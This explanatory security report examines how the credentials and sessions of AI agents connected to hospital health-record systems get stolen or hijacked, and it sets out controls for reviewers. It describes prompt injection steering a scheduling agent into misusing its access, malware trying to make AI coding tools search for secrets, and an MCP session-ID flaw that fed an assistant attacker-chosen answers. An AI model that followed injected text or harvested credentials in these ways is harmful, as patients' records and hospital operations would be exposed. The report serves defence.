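# Stolen credentials and hijacked sessions in AI agents connected to clinical systems

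## How an AI agent gets access to patient records

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and uses tools, with little or no human checking of each step. In a hospital, the most important tool is usually the electronic health record (EHR), the system where a hospital or clinic keeps patients' records, orders and appointments. An EHR requires callers to prove who they are with a credential, such as a password, key or token, before it releases anything. An agent that works with patient records therefore needs its own credentials or borrows someone else's, and anyone who copies them can often do whatever the agent can do. In the United States, these credentials mostly give access to protected health information (PHI), the identifiable health data covered by the privacy law HIPAA.

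### What clinical agents do

Much of the work that AI agents do with patient records is clerical. Epic, whose electronic health record system has 43.7% of the acute-care market according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), sells an assistant for clinicians called Art. Art summarizes the chart before a visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the note. It also queues up orders based on what the doctor and patient said, according to Epic's *Real results right now*. Another Epic product, Penny, does billing work, including prior authorization, the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay for a drug or procedure.

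Other companies connect to Epic from outside. Since September 2026, hospitals have been able to link Epic to ChatGPT so that clinicians can ask questions about a patient's chart, such as what has changed since the last visit. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) names HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and five others as launch partners. Amazon Connect Health verifies patients and books or cancels their appointments in Epic, according to AWS's *Epic EHR integration*.

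Some of these products are agents only in a loose sense. Art leaves its draft notes for a clinician to review, and the ChatGPT connection can only read. The software has to hold valid credentials for the record whether or not it acts on its own, so the distinction matters less for credential security.

It is harder to tell how common agents are. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% said their organization had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. It also found that 72% said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the subject, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. Even a much lower rate of unapproved use would be a problem, because a hospital cannot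 revoke credentials it does not know about.

### Who may hold the credentials

The hospital creates the accounts in its EHR and decides what each account can access. The EHR company supplies the software that checks credentials, and also runs any agents it builds itself. An outside agent vendor usually has to hold a credential that identifies its agent to the hospital's system.

The vendor may rely on a model provider, the company whose language model does the reasoning. The model provider doesn't need access to the EHR, since the vendor's software can fetch a record and pass on only the text. In the ChatGPT connection, though, OpenAI is both the vendor and the model provider. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, hospital administrators don't enter a client ID or client secret because OpenAI manages the app's registration with Epic.

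A tool server is a program that sits between the model and the data and gives the model a set of actions it can take, such as "find open slots". Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data sources. CharmHealth, a smaller EHR company, runs an MCP server for its own records. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Epic intends to support MCP connections in both directions in 2027, though the company has not specified which functions outside agents will be able to use.

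The chain may also include a company the hospital has never heard of. Nango sells ready-made connections to software developers. In Nango's *How to register your own Epic app*, the developer generates a private key and gives it to Nango, which signs requests to Epic on the developer's behalf. The developer does this once, and every health system it later connects reuses the same client ID and key. Epic (2022) instead advises developers to use a different key or secret for each customer, and for test and production systems. If the key is shared, a theft at one company could expose the records of every hospital that had switched the app on.

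### Four ways in

The crudest way for an agent to get in is to use a clinician's own login and click through the same browser screens a person would. After login, the site stores a session cookie in the browser, a value that lets later requests pass without another login. From then on, the agent can do whatever that clinician can do, and the EHR has no good way to tell the two apart. Developers work this way partly because software operating the screens can sometimes reach more of a workflow than the official interface allows, according to Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health, whom Deans quotes. Seth Howard of Epic countered that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run.

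An API key, which is simpler still, is a fixed secret string that identifies the calling program. The program sends it with each request, and it usually remains valid until someone cancels it. Epic recommends against such methods except in limited cases, partly because they typically lack fine-grained control over which records the program can access. A client secret is also a fixed string, but the program exchanges it for temporary passes. Client secrets are in current use. *FHIR R4 System App* (Gjoci, 2025), a post on Oracle's developer forum, describes an app that has a client ID and client secret, runs with no user present, and requests permission to create and update patients' documents. Medplum, which makes software for building health apps, recommends using a signature instead of a client secret when developers want to avoid sending a shared secret over the network.

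The remaining two ways both use FHIR, the standard format and web interface through which software reads and writes health records. SMART on FHIR sets the rules for giving an app or service permission to use a FHIR interface. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the general web standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. In a SMART app launch, a user opens the app and grants it access. In SMART Backend Services, the hospital sets the permissions beforehand and no user is present. Hewitt's *Getting Started with open.epic* lists both among the workflows that Epic supports.

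"MCP is just an API," Keeler said. A tool server that uses it still needs a credential for the EHR behind it, so MCP does not add a fifth way for an agent to get access.

The rest of this report uses an invented example of a scheduling agent at a hospital with 400,000 patient records. During the day, appointment desk staff open it as an app from inside the EHR and ask it to find or move bookings. Overnight, it runs as a backend service, filling cancelled slots from the waiting list while nobody is logged in. An outside vendor runs the agent, which has an API key for the messaging company it uses to text patients. Its work is close to that of Amazon Connect Health.

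### By day: the SMART app launch

HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR and the SMART rules, describes the exchange in *App Launch*. For the hypothetical agent, the exchange goes as follows.

1. **Registration.** The vendor registers the app once with the hospital's authorization server, the system that checks a client's identity and issues its tokens. The vendor supplies the fixed web addresses to which the server may send users back, and gets a client ID, which works like a username. If the app runs on a server that can keep a secret, it counts as "confidential", and the vendor also registers a way for it to prove its identity, preferably a public key. An app that runs entirely in a browser or on a phone is usually "public", because a user or attacker could extract any secret built into it.

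2. **Launch.** A scheduler who is already logged in to the EHR opens the agent. The EHR sends the browser to the app's registered address with an identifier for this particular launch.

3. **Request.** The app sends the browser to the authorization server with its client ID and the scopes it wants. A scope is the part of a token that says which kinds of record it may reach and whether it may read, search or change them. The app also makes up a random value, the code verifier, which it keeps to itself for now. It sends only a hash, a scrambled form from which nobody can feasibly work back to the original.

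4. **Code.** The authorization server applies the hospital's policy, and may ask the scheduler to approve. If the answer is yes, it sends the browser back to the app's registered address carrying an authorization code, which usually expires within about a minute.

5. **Exchange.** The app sends the code and the code verifier straight to the authorization server. A confidential app proves its identity as well. In return it gets an access token, a short-lived pass that it will send with each request and that states what the caller may do. The server may add a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that the app can exchange for new access tokens without the user logging in again.

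6. **Use and renewal.** The app attaches the access token to every FHIR request. When the token expires, the app trades in the refresh token for another, with the same scopes or fewer. The app can ask for "online" access, which lasts only while the scheduler stays logged in, or "offline" access, which continues after the scheduler has gone home.

The code travels through the browser, where other software might intercept it. The code verifier protects against this. A thief who intercepts the code in step 4 has only the hash from step 3, not the verifier, so the server will refuse the exchange.

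The agent never receives the scheduler's password, and it can do no more than the scheduler's permissions allow. OpenAI's connection to Epic follows the same principle. Each clinician signs in to Epic individually, and OpenAI tells users that the plugin cannot override the limits on which charts each clinician may open.

### By night: SMART Backend Services

When an AI agent runs overnight, no staff member is there to approve its access, so the agent must prove its own identity when it requests an access token. It does this with a private key called a signing key. HL7's *Client Authentication* covers the key, and a companion HL7 specification covers the rest of the exchange.

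1. **Key pair.** The vendor generates two matching keys. It keeps the private one, the signing key, and publishes the public one at a web address that it registers with the hospital's authorization server. HL7 strongly prefers this to handing over the public key as a file, since the vendor can then replace its keys by updating the page.

2. **Advance permission.** Hospital staff decide what the agent may reach before it makes its first request.

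3. **Assertion.** When the agent needs access, its software writes a short statement containing its client ID, the address of the authorization server, an expiry time at most five minutes away and an identifier that it will never use again. It signs the statement with the signing key.

4. **Exchange.** The authorization server checks the signature against the public key, confirms that it has not seen the identifier before, and checks the requested scopes against what the hospital allowed. Then it issues an access token that lasts a few minutes.

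5. **Use and repeat.** The agent sends the access token with its FHIR requests. HL7 advises servers not to issue refresh tokens here. The agent can simply sign another assertion.

Setting up Amazon Connect Health at a hospital is a real example of the second step. The hospital's Epic administrator creates a backend user account and gives it permission for each of the sixteen functions on a list from AWS. These include looking up patients, reading their demographic and insurance details, finding open slots, and booking and cancelling appointments. None gives access to clinical notes, test results or medications. AWS generates a separate web address for each customer's public keys, so AWS, not the hospital, presumably holds the matching signing keys.

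The secrets in the two flows differ a good deal in what a caller can get for them:

| Secret | Who holds it | What it buys | What else the caller needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization code | The browser, then the app, for about a minute | An access token, sometimes a refresh token | The code verifier, plus proof of identity if the app is confidential |
| Refresh token | The daytime app | New access tokens | Proof of identity if the app is confidential; no other secret if it is public |
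| Signed assertion | The overnight service, for up to five minutes | One access token | Nothing, but the server accepts it only once |
| Signing key | The vendor, or a company that signs for it | New assertions for as long as the public key stays registered | The client ID |
| Access token | Either version of the agent | Patient data, within its scopes | Nothing |

### Proving who is calling and deciding what they may do

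Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. The US certification rules for health software, in a passage that Epic quotes to its developers, require the software to verify that a user "is the one claimed" and then establish what type of access that user has. In the overnight flow, the signature authenticates the caller, while the hospital's advance permission and the scopes determine what the caller may do.

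An agent's access depends on both its token's scopes and the permissions of the underlying account. In HL7's description, a token whose scopes cover every kind of record still reaches only the records that account is permitted to access. The daytime agent is limited by the scheduler's permissions, and the overnight agent by the policy the hospital set for that client. The EHR and the people who configure it determine these permissions, which neither SMART nor FHIR defines, so someone judging a connection has to look at the account as well as the token.

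An incident at an Ontario hospital shows how authentication can succeed when authorization is out of date. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September 2024 an AI note-taker joined a virtual meeting about liver patients through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. The account and the invitation were still valid because no one had withdrawn them when the physician left, so the note-taker could join without anyone breaking in.

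Most of the credentials described so far are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy, including a thief. The access token in both SMART flows is a bearer credential, and HL7 describes it as a message to the FHIR server that "the 'message bearer' has been authorized". The server checks that the token has not expired and that its scopes cover the request. In the app launch, it also checks that the token is meant for that server. A copied token passes these checks from any computer until it expires.

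HL7 warns that an app can leak its access token without a break-in. A patient's record sometimes contains a link to data on another server, and if the app sends its token when it follows the link, whoever runs that server can use the token. Session cookies and API keys can generally also be used by anyone who obtains them, but a key-bound token works only with proof that the caller holds a particular private key. The signing key is safer in one respect because the agent never sends it anywhere, but a thief who copies it from the vendor's storage can sign assertions just as the vendor can.

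### How agents differ from ordinary integrations

Hospitals routinely connect software to their patient records. Epic (2026) counts more than 3,700 connected apps, and many integrations already run fast and unattended. HL7's examples for Backend Services include a system that queries the EHR every minute for bed use and shows the figures on a wall display, and another that monitors incoming lab results and raises alerts.

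The bed monitor sends the same request every minute, whatever the last response was. The scheduling agent's language model picks its next action based on text it reads, such as a patient's message or the comment field of an appointment. Anyone who can write text that the agent reads therefore has some chance of steering it. In a prompt injection, someone places text in that material and the agent follows it as an instruction. Experts whom Bettelheim consulted worry that an outsider could use prompt injection to take over a bot under a physician's supervision, have it look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. The outsider would not need to steal a credential, because the agent already has one.

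This makes running unattended a bigger problem for the invented agent than for the bed monitor, which will probably do nothing worse than show a wrong number on a wall. If someone tricks the invented agent at two in the morning into cancelling Monday's clinics, no scheduler is watching, and the agent can cancel many appointments before the desk opens.

Agents also tend to hold credentials for more than one system. The invented agent has its EHR credentials and the API key for text messages, and it may need another key for the language model. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that Epic's own agents can now find information and carry out tasks in other companies' software. Each of these connections needs some credential for the other company's system. Bettelheim writes that when one agent has broad access to health records, billing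 and communications, information could be removed, passwords changed and doctors' orders altered.

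## Where stored keys and tokens are stolen

An AI agent's credentials have to be stored between requests. The vendor of the hypothetical scheduling agent has to store the agent's signing key, refresh tokens and API key for text messages. These are strings of characters in a file, a database or a program's memory, and anyone who can read them there can copy them. The thief doesn't need access to the hospital's network, and the EHR's logs will show no sign of the theft until someone uses the copy.

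The best-documented thefts happened outside medicine, mainly to programmers and companies that use sales software. The evidence from health care is weaker because it mostly concerns keys left in public view, which may never have been stolen.

### Source code and container images

Programmers sometimes type a working key into their code, often just to test a connection, and then save the code to a shared repository. Keys get into container images in much the same way. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and developers upload images to online registries for servers to download. If the repository or registry is public, anyone can copy the key.

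Morag (2026), in *15,000+ Leaked Healthcare Secrets Found*, describes a search of public repositories and registries for keys connected with health care. Morag works for Flare, which sells monitoring for leaked credentials. Each item had to match both a name that programmers commonly give to secrets, such as "OPENAI_API_KEY" or "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY", and an ordinary word such as "hospital", "clinic", "patient" or "biotech". The search, published in July 2026, returned 15,476 items, and Morag concentrated on the 231 that Flare considered most critical.

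One of those cases closely resembles the invented agent. A health technology company in South America sells AI-assisted software for scheduling appointments and communicating with patients. It had put a container image in a public registry, and the image's manifest, the file that describes its contents, exposed the credentials of a large health organization. They included administrator credentials for the medical application, full access to a PostgreSQL database, credentials for Google's cloud, administrator access to the email system and API keys for Claude and ChatGPT. The company's developers were still updating the image regularly. Morag thinks the health organization probably doesn't know about the leak, because its own systems were never involved.

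If the image that contains the AI agent also contains the database password, a thief could use that password to connect to the database directly, bypassing any limits on what the agent may request.

In another case, a public registry under someone's personal account held what appeared to be part of a health organization's software, with full access to a MongoDB database. The account's email address belonged to a company that provides programming services to health organizations, so Morag concludes that an outside contractor had used a personal registry for development. A hospital that checked only its vendor's official accounts would have missed the leak.

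The individual cases are more useful than the total. A query for the names of secrets could also match a sample file with a blank value, or a student's project that contains the word "patient". Morag does not explain how Flare chose the 231 critical items, and Flare has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. The study also doesn't show that anyone used these credentials to open a patient's record. It is good evidence that such leaks happen, including at a company that makes AI scheduling tools, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely its own vendor is to have one.

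Morag also describes a company that builds AI and cloud software for hospitals. Its public repository contained administrator credentials for email and a database, cloud keys, encryption keys and default production passwords. Someone has since removed them all, but Flare had already indexed them, and attackers routinely copy newly published code to search it for keys. Morag presents the case as a warning against deleting a key without replacing it, though Flare's evidence doesn't show whether the company cancelled the keys.

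Many organizations leave leaked credentials active for years. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, tracks a set of credentials that it confirmed as valid in 2022. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% a year later.

GitGuardian found that private code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, probably because programmers are less careful when they think no outsider is looking. About 28% of the incidents it studied began outside code repositories, in places such as Slack messages and Jira tickets, where people paste keys to solve urgent problems.

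A reviewer should therefore ask whether the vendor scans its finished container images and the full history of its code, including code in contractors' accounts, since a deleted key usually survives in older versions. The reviewer could also ask about the last key that leaked and how long the vendor took to cancel it, not just to remove it from the code. The hospital can also search public repositories for its own name and the web address of its FHIR server.

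### Configuration files on the agent's machine

An agent needs its keys when it starts, so someone has to store them where the software can find them, often in a plain text file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains why this is so common among MCP tool servers. MCP has included OAuth since March 2025, but many of the outside services people want to connect don't support it, so the tool server requires a long-lived API key instead.

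The invented agent would face this problem even at a hospital with a well-run FHIR interface. It uses OAuth to access the EHR, but the text-messaging company may accept only an API key. The overnight service's signing key must also be stored, no matter how short-lived the service's access tokens are.

Writers on agent security often repeat two sets of figures about MCP. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes giving agents hardware-protected keys, repeats both. Both sets come from security companies, and they measure different things.

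Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, studied how tool servers expect to receive credentials. Skverer's team at Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README, which usually explains how to set up the software. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, long-lived strings that let a program act for the user who created them. Only 8.5% used OAuth.

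Ganesan gives the number of servers as 5,205, but about 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real MCP server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The language model also couldn't identify the kind of credential that 26.4% of the servers used, and Skverer warns that it probably misjudged some of the servers it classified as needing one. A README describes only the setup its author suggests. A hospital might fetch the same API key from secure storage each time the agent starts, and this method would still count the key as static. Even so, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, and only a large number of errors would reverse that. Astrix sells products for managing agents' credentials.

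In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, were valid. The number of working secrets may be higher, because GitGuardian can't test some kinds automatically. It partly blames official setup guides, which often have users paste an API key directly into the file.

Of the valid secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). A connection string usually contains a database's address, username and password on one line, so it can be worth more to a thief than a key for a web search service. Neither company reported separate figures for health care.

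Many developers move keys from the configuration file to environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Skverer found that 79% of the servers using API keys read them from environment variables. This keeps the key out of the source code, but other software running under the same account can still read it, and the value is often loaded from a text file anyway.

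The best check is to inspect the running agent rather than a diagram of it. The vendor should be able to show the reviewer the agent's configuration with secret values masked, and point out every place where a secret appears as readable text. The reviewer can then ask which accounts on the machine can open those files and whether backups include them. If the agent uses MCP, each tool server needs the same check, because each may hold a different key.

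### Malicious software packages

Developers build modern programs partly from downloaded packages of ready-made code, which in turn download other packages. An attacker who takes control of one package can add code that runs on every machine that installs it. That code normally has the same permissions as the person or program that ran the installation, so it can read whatever keys they can read.

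In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing software. The added code searched each machine for access tokens, private keys and API keys, and posted what it found to public repositories on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different credentials in 1,079 of these repositories, a figure that approximates the number of machines they came from. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian checked them.

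The malicious code also tried, with less success, to make AI coding tools on the victims' machines do some of the searching. Of the 366 machines where it tried this, only 95 produced the requested file, and GitGuardian believes that many of the AI tools refused. But the attackers didn't depend on these tools, since the code was searching the usual places itself.

GitHub quickly deleted most of the repositories holding the stolen credentials, but deleting them did not revoke the credentials. On August 28, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, 11,168 of which were valid. A vendor that kept its agent's signing key in a private repository could have had it stolen this way.

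A larger series of attacks began the following month. Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole the tokens developers use to publish packages, then added itself to the packages those developers maintained. A second wave in November 2025 infected 754 packages within about two days. GitGuardian's *Shai-Hulud 2* reports that this wave exposed 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 were still valid when the company tested them. More were probably valid when they were stolen, because some victims had replaced theirs before the test.

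GitGuardian later traced these secrets to 6,943 machines and found that 59% were build servers rather than personal computers. A build server automatically assembles and tests software, and it often holds the keys needed to put it into use. Protecting developers' laptops would therefore have covered less than half of the machines.

Attackers have also targeted software used to build AI agents. LiteLLM, for example, is a package that lets programs call language models from many companies. According to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), compromised versions of it stole cloud credentials, API tokens and server login keys from developers' machines.

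Ganesan attributes the Nx thefts to tokens and keys being stored on disk where any local process could read them. An operating system can stop a program from reading files that belong to another account, but this doesn't help when the malicious package runs under the same account as the software that installed it, as it usually does. If the scheduling agent can read its signing key from a file, so can every package inside the agent.

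Moving a key to a vault, a separate service for storing secrets, does not fully protect it. Datadog Security Labs found that Shai-Hulud's code had modules for collecting secrets from cloud accounts and from HashiCorp Vault, a widely used vault product. If a machine can open the vault without a person present, malicious code on that machine may be able to open it too.

These attacks mostly hit developers and their build systems, and none targeted hospitals. But vendors of clinical agents use the same kinds of packages and have no special protection against these attacks.

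The most useful question to ask a vendor is whether new package versions reach its systems automatically. All the Nx leaks that GitGuardian counted in its first analysis happened within about fifteen hours. A vendor that fixes the exact version of every package and waits several days before accepting a new one would probably have avoided them. The reviewer should also ask whether any laptop or build server holds a credential that works on real patient records, since developers can do most of their work with test credentials and invented patients.

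### Vendors that hold many customers' tokens

An attacker who breaks into one hospital's agent gets that hospital's credentials. The vendor's systems are a much better target because they may hold credentials for all of its customers.

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. It isn't a medical product, but businesses connected it to their other systems much as a hospital connects an agent to an EHR. Many linked it to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

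Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports what the security firm Mandiant found when it investigated the theft. Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. They used personal access tokens to explore the account and look for secrets. From there they reached Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and took Drift customers' tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used the stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Because the tokens were genuine, the attacker needed no flaw in Salesforce, and customers' passwords and second login steps gave no protection.

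The attacker then searched the exported data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. People put these in support requests, which companies keep in Salesforce. One theft of stored credentials could therefore lead to others at companies that had never used Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. A week later, Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

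The way a customer had connected Drift determined who could cancel the affected credentials. For OAuth connections, Salesloft could disable the affected tokens for all customers at once by replacing its own client keys. Customers who had connected a service with an API key had to cancel the key with that service themselves. The invented hospital would also have to cancel the agent's text-messaging key itself if the hospital, rather than the vendor, held the messaging account.

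Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* (2025) lists 31 by name, and none is a hospital, clinic or health insurer. Most are software companies, and several, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CyberArk, sell security products. But the list covers less than 5% of the 700, so there could be health organizations among the rest. A hospital could also have been affected indirectly if one of its staff had sent a password to a supplier's support desk.

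Another theft came to light in April 2026. It began with AI office tools that Context.ai offered to consumers and that the victim had never bought. Trend Micro (2026) traces the case to about February 2026, when a computer at Context.ai was infected with Lumma Stealer, malware that takes saved passwords and session cookies. Context.ai's statement, *Security Update*, says that the company found an intruder in its Amazon cloud systems, hired investigators and shut those systems down. At the time, it informed one customer it had identified as affected.

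About a month later, Context.ai learned that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. One of those users worked at Vercel, a company that hosts other companies' websites and applications, and had signed up with a work account. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's work Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then reached some customers' environment variables.

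Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, and the attacker read variables that customers had not marked. Some of these evidently held secrets, since GitGuardian's *Vercel April 2026 Incident* (2026) reports that Vercel asked customers to replace secrets stored this way. Trend Micro describes the affected customers as an undisclosed but reportedly limited group, so it is unclear whether any of them handled health data.

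If the scheduling agent's vendor had hosted its software on Vercel and stored its messaging key in an unmarked variable, the hospital could have lost control of that key because a Vercel employee tried out Context.ai, an AI tool. An ordinary review of the vendor would not have turned up Context.ai.

A hospital can do more about the AI tools that its staff adopt without approval. An administrator can usually require approval before an employee gives an outside app access to a Google or Microsoft work account, and can list the apps that already have access. The reviewer should look at that list even if the clinical agent seems sound.

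A reviewer assessing the agent's vendor should mainly establish how much a single break-in would expose. Giving each hospital its own signing key, as Epic advises, helps little if the vendor stores all the keys in one database. The reviewer should ask whether an intruder in the vendor's code repositories could reach customers' tokens, as happened at Drift. It also helps to agree beforehand which credentials the vendor can cancel and which the hospital must cancel.

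During the Drift investigation, Salesloft gave customers a list of the network addresses that genuine Drift traffic came from, so they could treat traffic from any other address as suspicious. A hospital can ask for such a list before it connects an agent.

### Known attacks on health organizations

Thieves have used this kind of access to steal data from health companies. Health-ISAC, through which the health sector shares information about security threats, has warned of a rise in successful attacks by the extortion gang ShinyHunters. The gang often breaks into companies that connect online services and steals the OAuth tokens those connections use. The HIPAA Journal lists Medtronic, iRhythm, One Medical, DentaQuest and AdaptHealth among the gang's recent victims.

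These attacks may not have been token thefts. In one attack on a health organization, ShinyHunters claimed to have phoned employees and tricked them into giving up access to a Microsoft account, which it then used to reach company data. The accounts that The HIPAA Journal describes belonged to employees rather than clinical AI agents, and the connected services were general ones such as Microsoft 365, Salesforce and Dropbox.

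It would be wrong to count the breach at Xsolis, a US health AI company, as agent credential theft without knowing how the attackers got in. *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4 million people and exposed Social Security numbers and health insurance information, but these details don't establish the cause. The attackers may have stolen a credential from an AI system, or they may have used a method that would have worked against any company.

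None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of someone entering an EHR with a credential taken from a clinical AI agent. The closest is the South American scheduling company, whose container image exposed credentials for a medical application and a database, but Morag does not report that anyone used them. Attackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI vendor, and used them against its customers, but the data came from sales and support systems.

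This is only limited reassurance, because if a thief used a copy of the scheduling agent's signing key, the EHR would record the requests under the agent's name. The hospital might not notice, and even if it learned that patient data had leaked, it might never find out which credential the thief had used.

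## How live sessions are hijacked and agents are tricked into misusing access

An attacker can get the scheduling agent's access without finding a stored key, by copying an open session or tricking a member of staff into approving a new connection. They can also steer the agent into misusing its own credentials, without stealing any. People often call all of these attacks "session hijacking", but a control that stops one may do nothing about the others.

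| Attack | Password and second login step | Trace in the logs | Control that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied session | The real user has already passed both | No new login, but perhaps one session in use from two places | Tying the session to one device and ending it sooner |
| Approval by deceit | The real user passes both on the genuine login page | A new approval for an unfamiliar app or device | Requiring an administrator to approve apps, and blocking device-code sign-in |
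| Steered agent | Neither comes up, because the agent's own credential is valid | Normal-looking requests from the agent's usual address | Limiting which records the agent can reach and where it can send them |

### Copying a session after login

When a clinician logs in with a password and a code from a phone, the site checks both once. After that, it checks only the session cookie. A thief who sends a copy of that cookie can use the clinician's account without the password or phone code. The clinician's own session keeps working, so the clinician is unlikely to notice.

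Thieves often collect cookies with malware called infostealers, such as the Lumma Stealer that infected a computer at Context.ai. Criminals package what the malware finds on each machine into a file called a stealer log, which they sell or share.

Flare (2026), the company where Morag works, analyzed more than 154,000 stealer logs that contained access to a medical or hospital service. Nearly 74% of the infected devices held credentials for an electronic health or medical record system. About 900 logs contained access to systems such as Omnicell and BD Pyxis, which manage drug dispensing on hospital wards, including opioids and sedatives. The United States accounted for 48% of the logs.

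These results don't fully support Flare's headline that three in four compromised healthcare devices expose patient records. A log shows what the malware found on a computer at one moment. It doesn't show whether the password still worked, whether the account also required a phone code, or whether anyone used it to open a record. GitGuardian tested many of the leaked secrets it counted, but Flare's announcement gives no comparable figure. It also doesn't give the number of logs that held a usable session cookie for an EHR, or the number of logins that belonged to staff rather than to patients using a portal.

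The 74% is also a share of logs that Flare selected because they contained a healthcare login, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many of its own computers are infected. Many of the logs may be old. Flare reports that nearly 61,000 healthcare-related logs surfaced over the past two years. If that figure counts the same kind of log as the 154,000, most of the collection dates from before then, and many of the passwords in it have probably changed.

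Flare found that healthcare exposure rose 33% in a year, while infostealer logs across all industries fell by about 32% (Pennic, 2026, *3 in 4 Compromised Healthcare Devices Expose Patient Records, Flare Report Reveals*). Each month in 2025, criminals shared logs from roughly 2,900 devices with healthcare access.

Many hospitals use single sign-on, where one login opens email, the EHR and other systems. A thief who copies that session may not need a cookie from the EHR. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure*, which covers all industries, found credentials for company-wide login systems in nearly 14% of logs in November 2025, up from about 6% in January 2024.

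### Agents that use a logged-in browser

An agent that works through a clinician's browser session makes this theft easier and more damaging. A clinician logs out at the end of a shift, but an agent that works overnight needs the session to stay open, so a copied cookie remains useful for longer. A vendor that runs the browsers on its own servers may also hold live sessions for many clinicians in one place, much as Drift held its customers' tokens.

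The session also has no scopes to limit it, so a thief with a doctor's session cookie can read clinical notes and perhaps sign orders. The scheduling agent's access token can be issued without those permissions.

The agent itself may also be able to read the cookies. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents built with OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI assistant. They note that an OpenClaw agent on someone's own computer can by default reach all the files, credentials and services on it. They ran theirs on separate virtual machines, which let them choose which services to connect. A clinician who installs such an agent on a work laptop gives it access to every site where the browser is logged in, including sites the agent doesn't need for its job.

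Using a copied cookie doesn't require a new login, so the EHR's logs won't show one. They may show the same session in use from two network addresses, which is easier to spot if the agent always runs from a known address. Odd hours and very fast clicking might give away a thief using a doctor's session, but they are normal for an agent. Device-bound cookies can prevent a copy from working elsewhere, though they don't help if the attacker controls the device.

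A hospital can avoid much of this risk by connecting the agent through FHIR wherever FHIR supports the task. If the task requires a browser, the agent should have its own browser profile, with nothing else logged in.

### Session identifiers in MCP

Agents can also have sessions with their tool servers. In earlier versions of MCP, a server could give each client a session ID, which the client sent back with later requests. The ID was meant only to help the server tell conversations apart. *MCP Security Best Practices 2025* prohibits servers from using sessions for authentication. A server that broke this rule would let in anyone who had a copy of the ID.

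The current version of MCP, released on July 28, 2026, has no such sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something between requests now creates a "handle", such as a reference number for an unfinished task, and the agent sends it back as ordinary tool input.

A careless server could repeat the old mistake by accepting one of the new handles as proof of identity. If the scheduling agent's tool server did this with the handle for a half-finished rebooking, anyone who obtained the handle might be able to see or change that booking. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires servers that use authorization to verify every request, and forbids them to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends that servers generate handles at random and link each one to the user named in the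 verified token, so that no one else can use it.

This link matters because handles are likely to leak. The language model processes them as ordinary text, so they can end up in transcripts and debugging logs that nobody protects as carefully as a password.

In 2025, the software company JFrog found that oatpp-mcp, a package for building MCP servers, created predictable session IDs and sometimes reused them. An outsider who could reach the server over the network could work out the ID of another user's session and send requests under it. The server would then send the replies to that user's agent.

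In this attack, the attacker puts false information into the session rather than taking data out. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked Claude to find an image-processing package, and Claude presented the attacker's choice instead of the real answer. A scheduling agent attacked the same way could receive a false list of open appointments and book patients into slots that don't exist.

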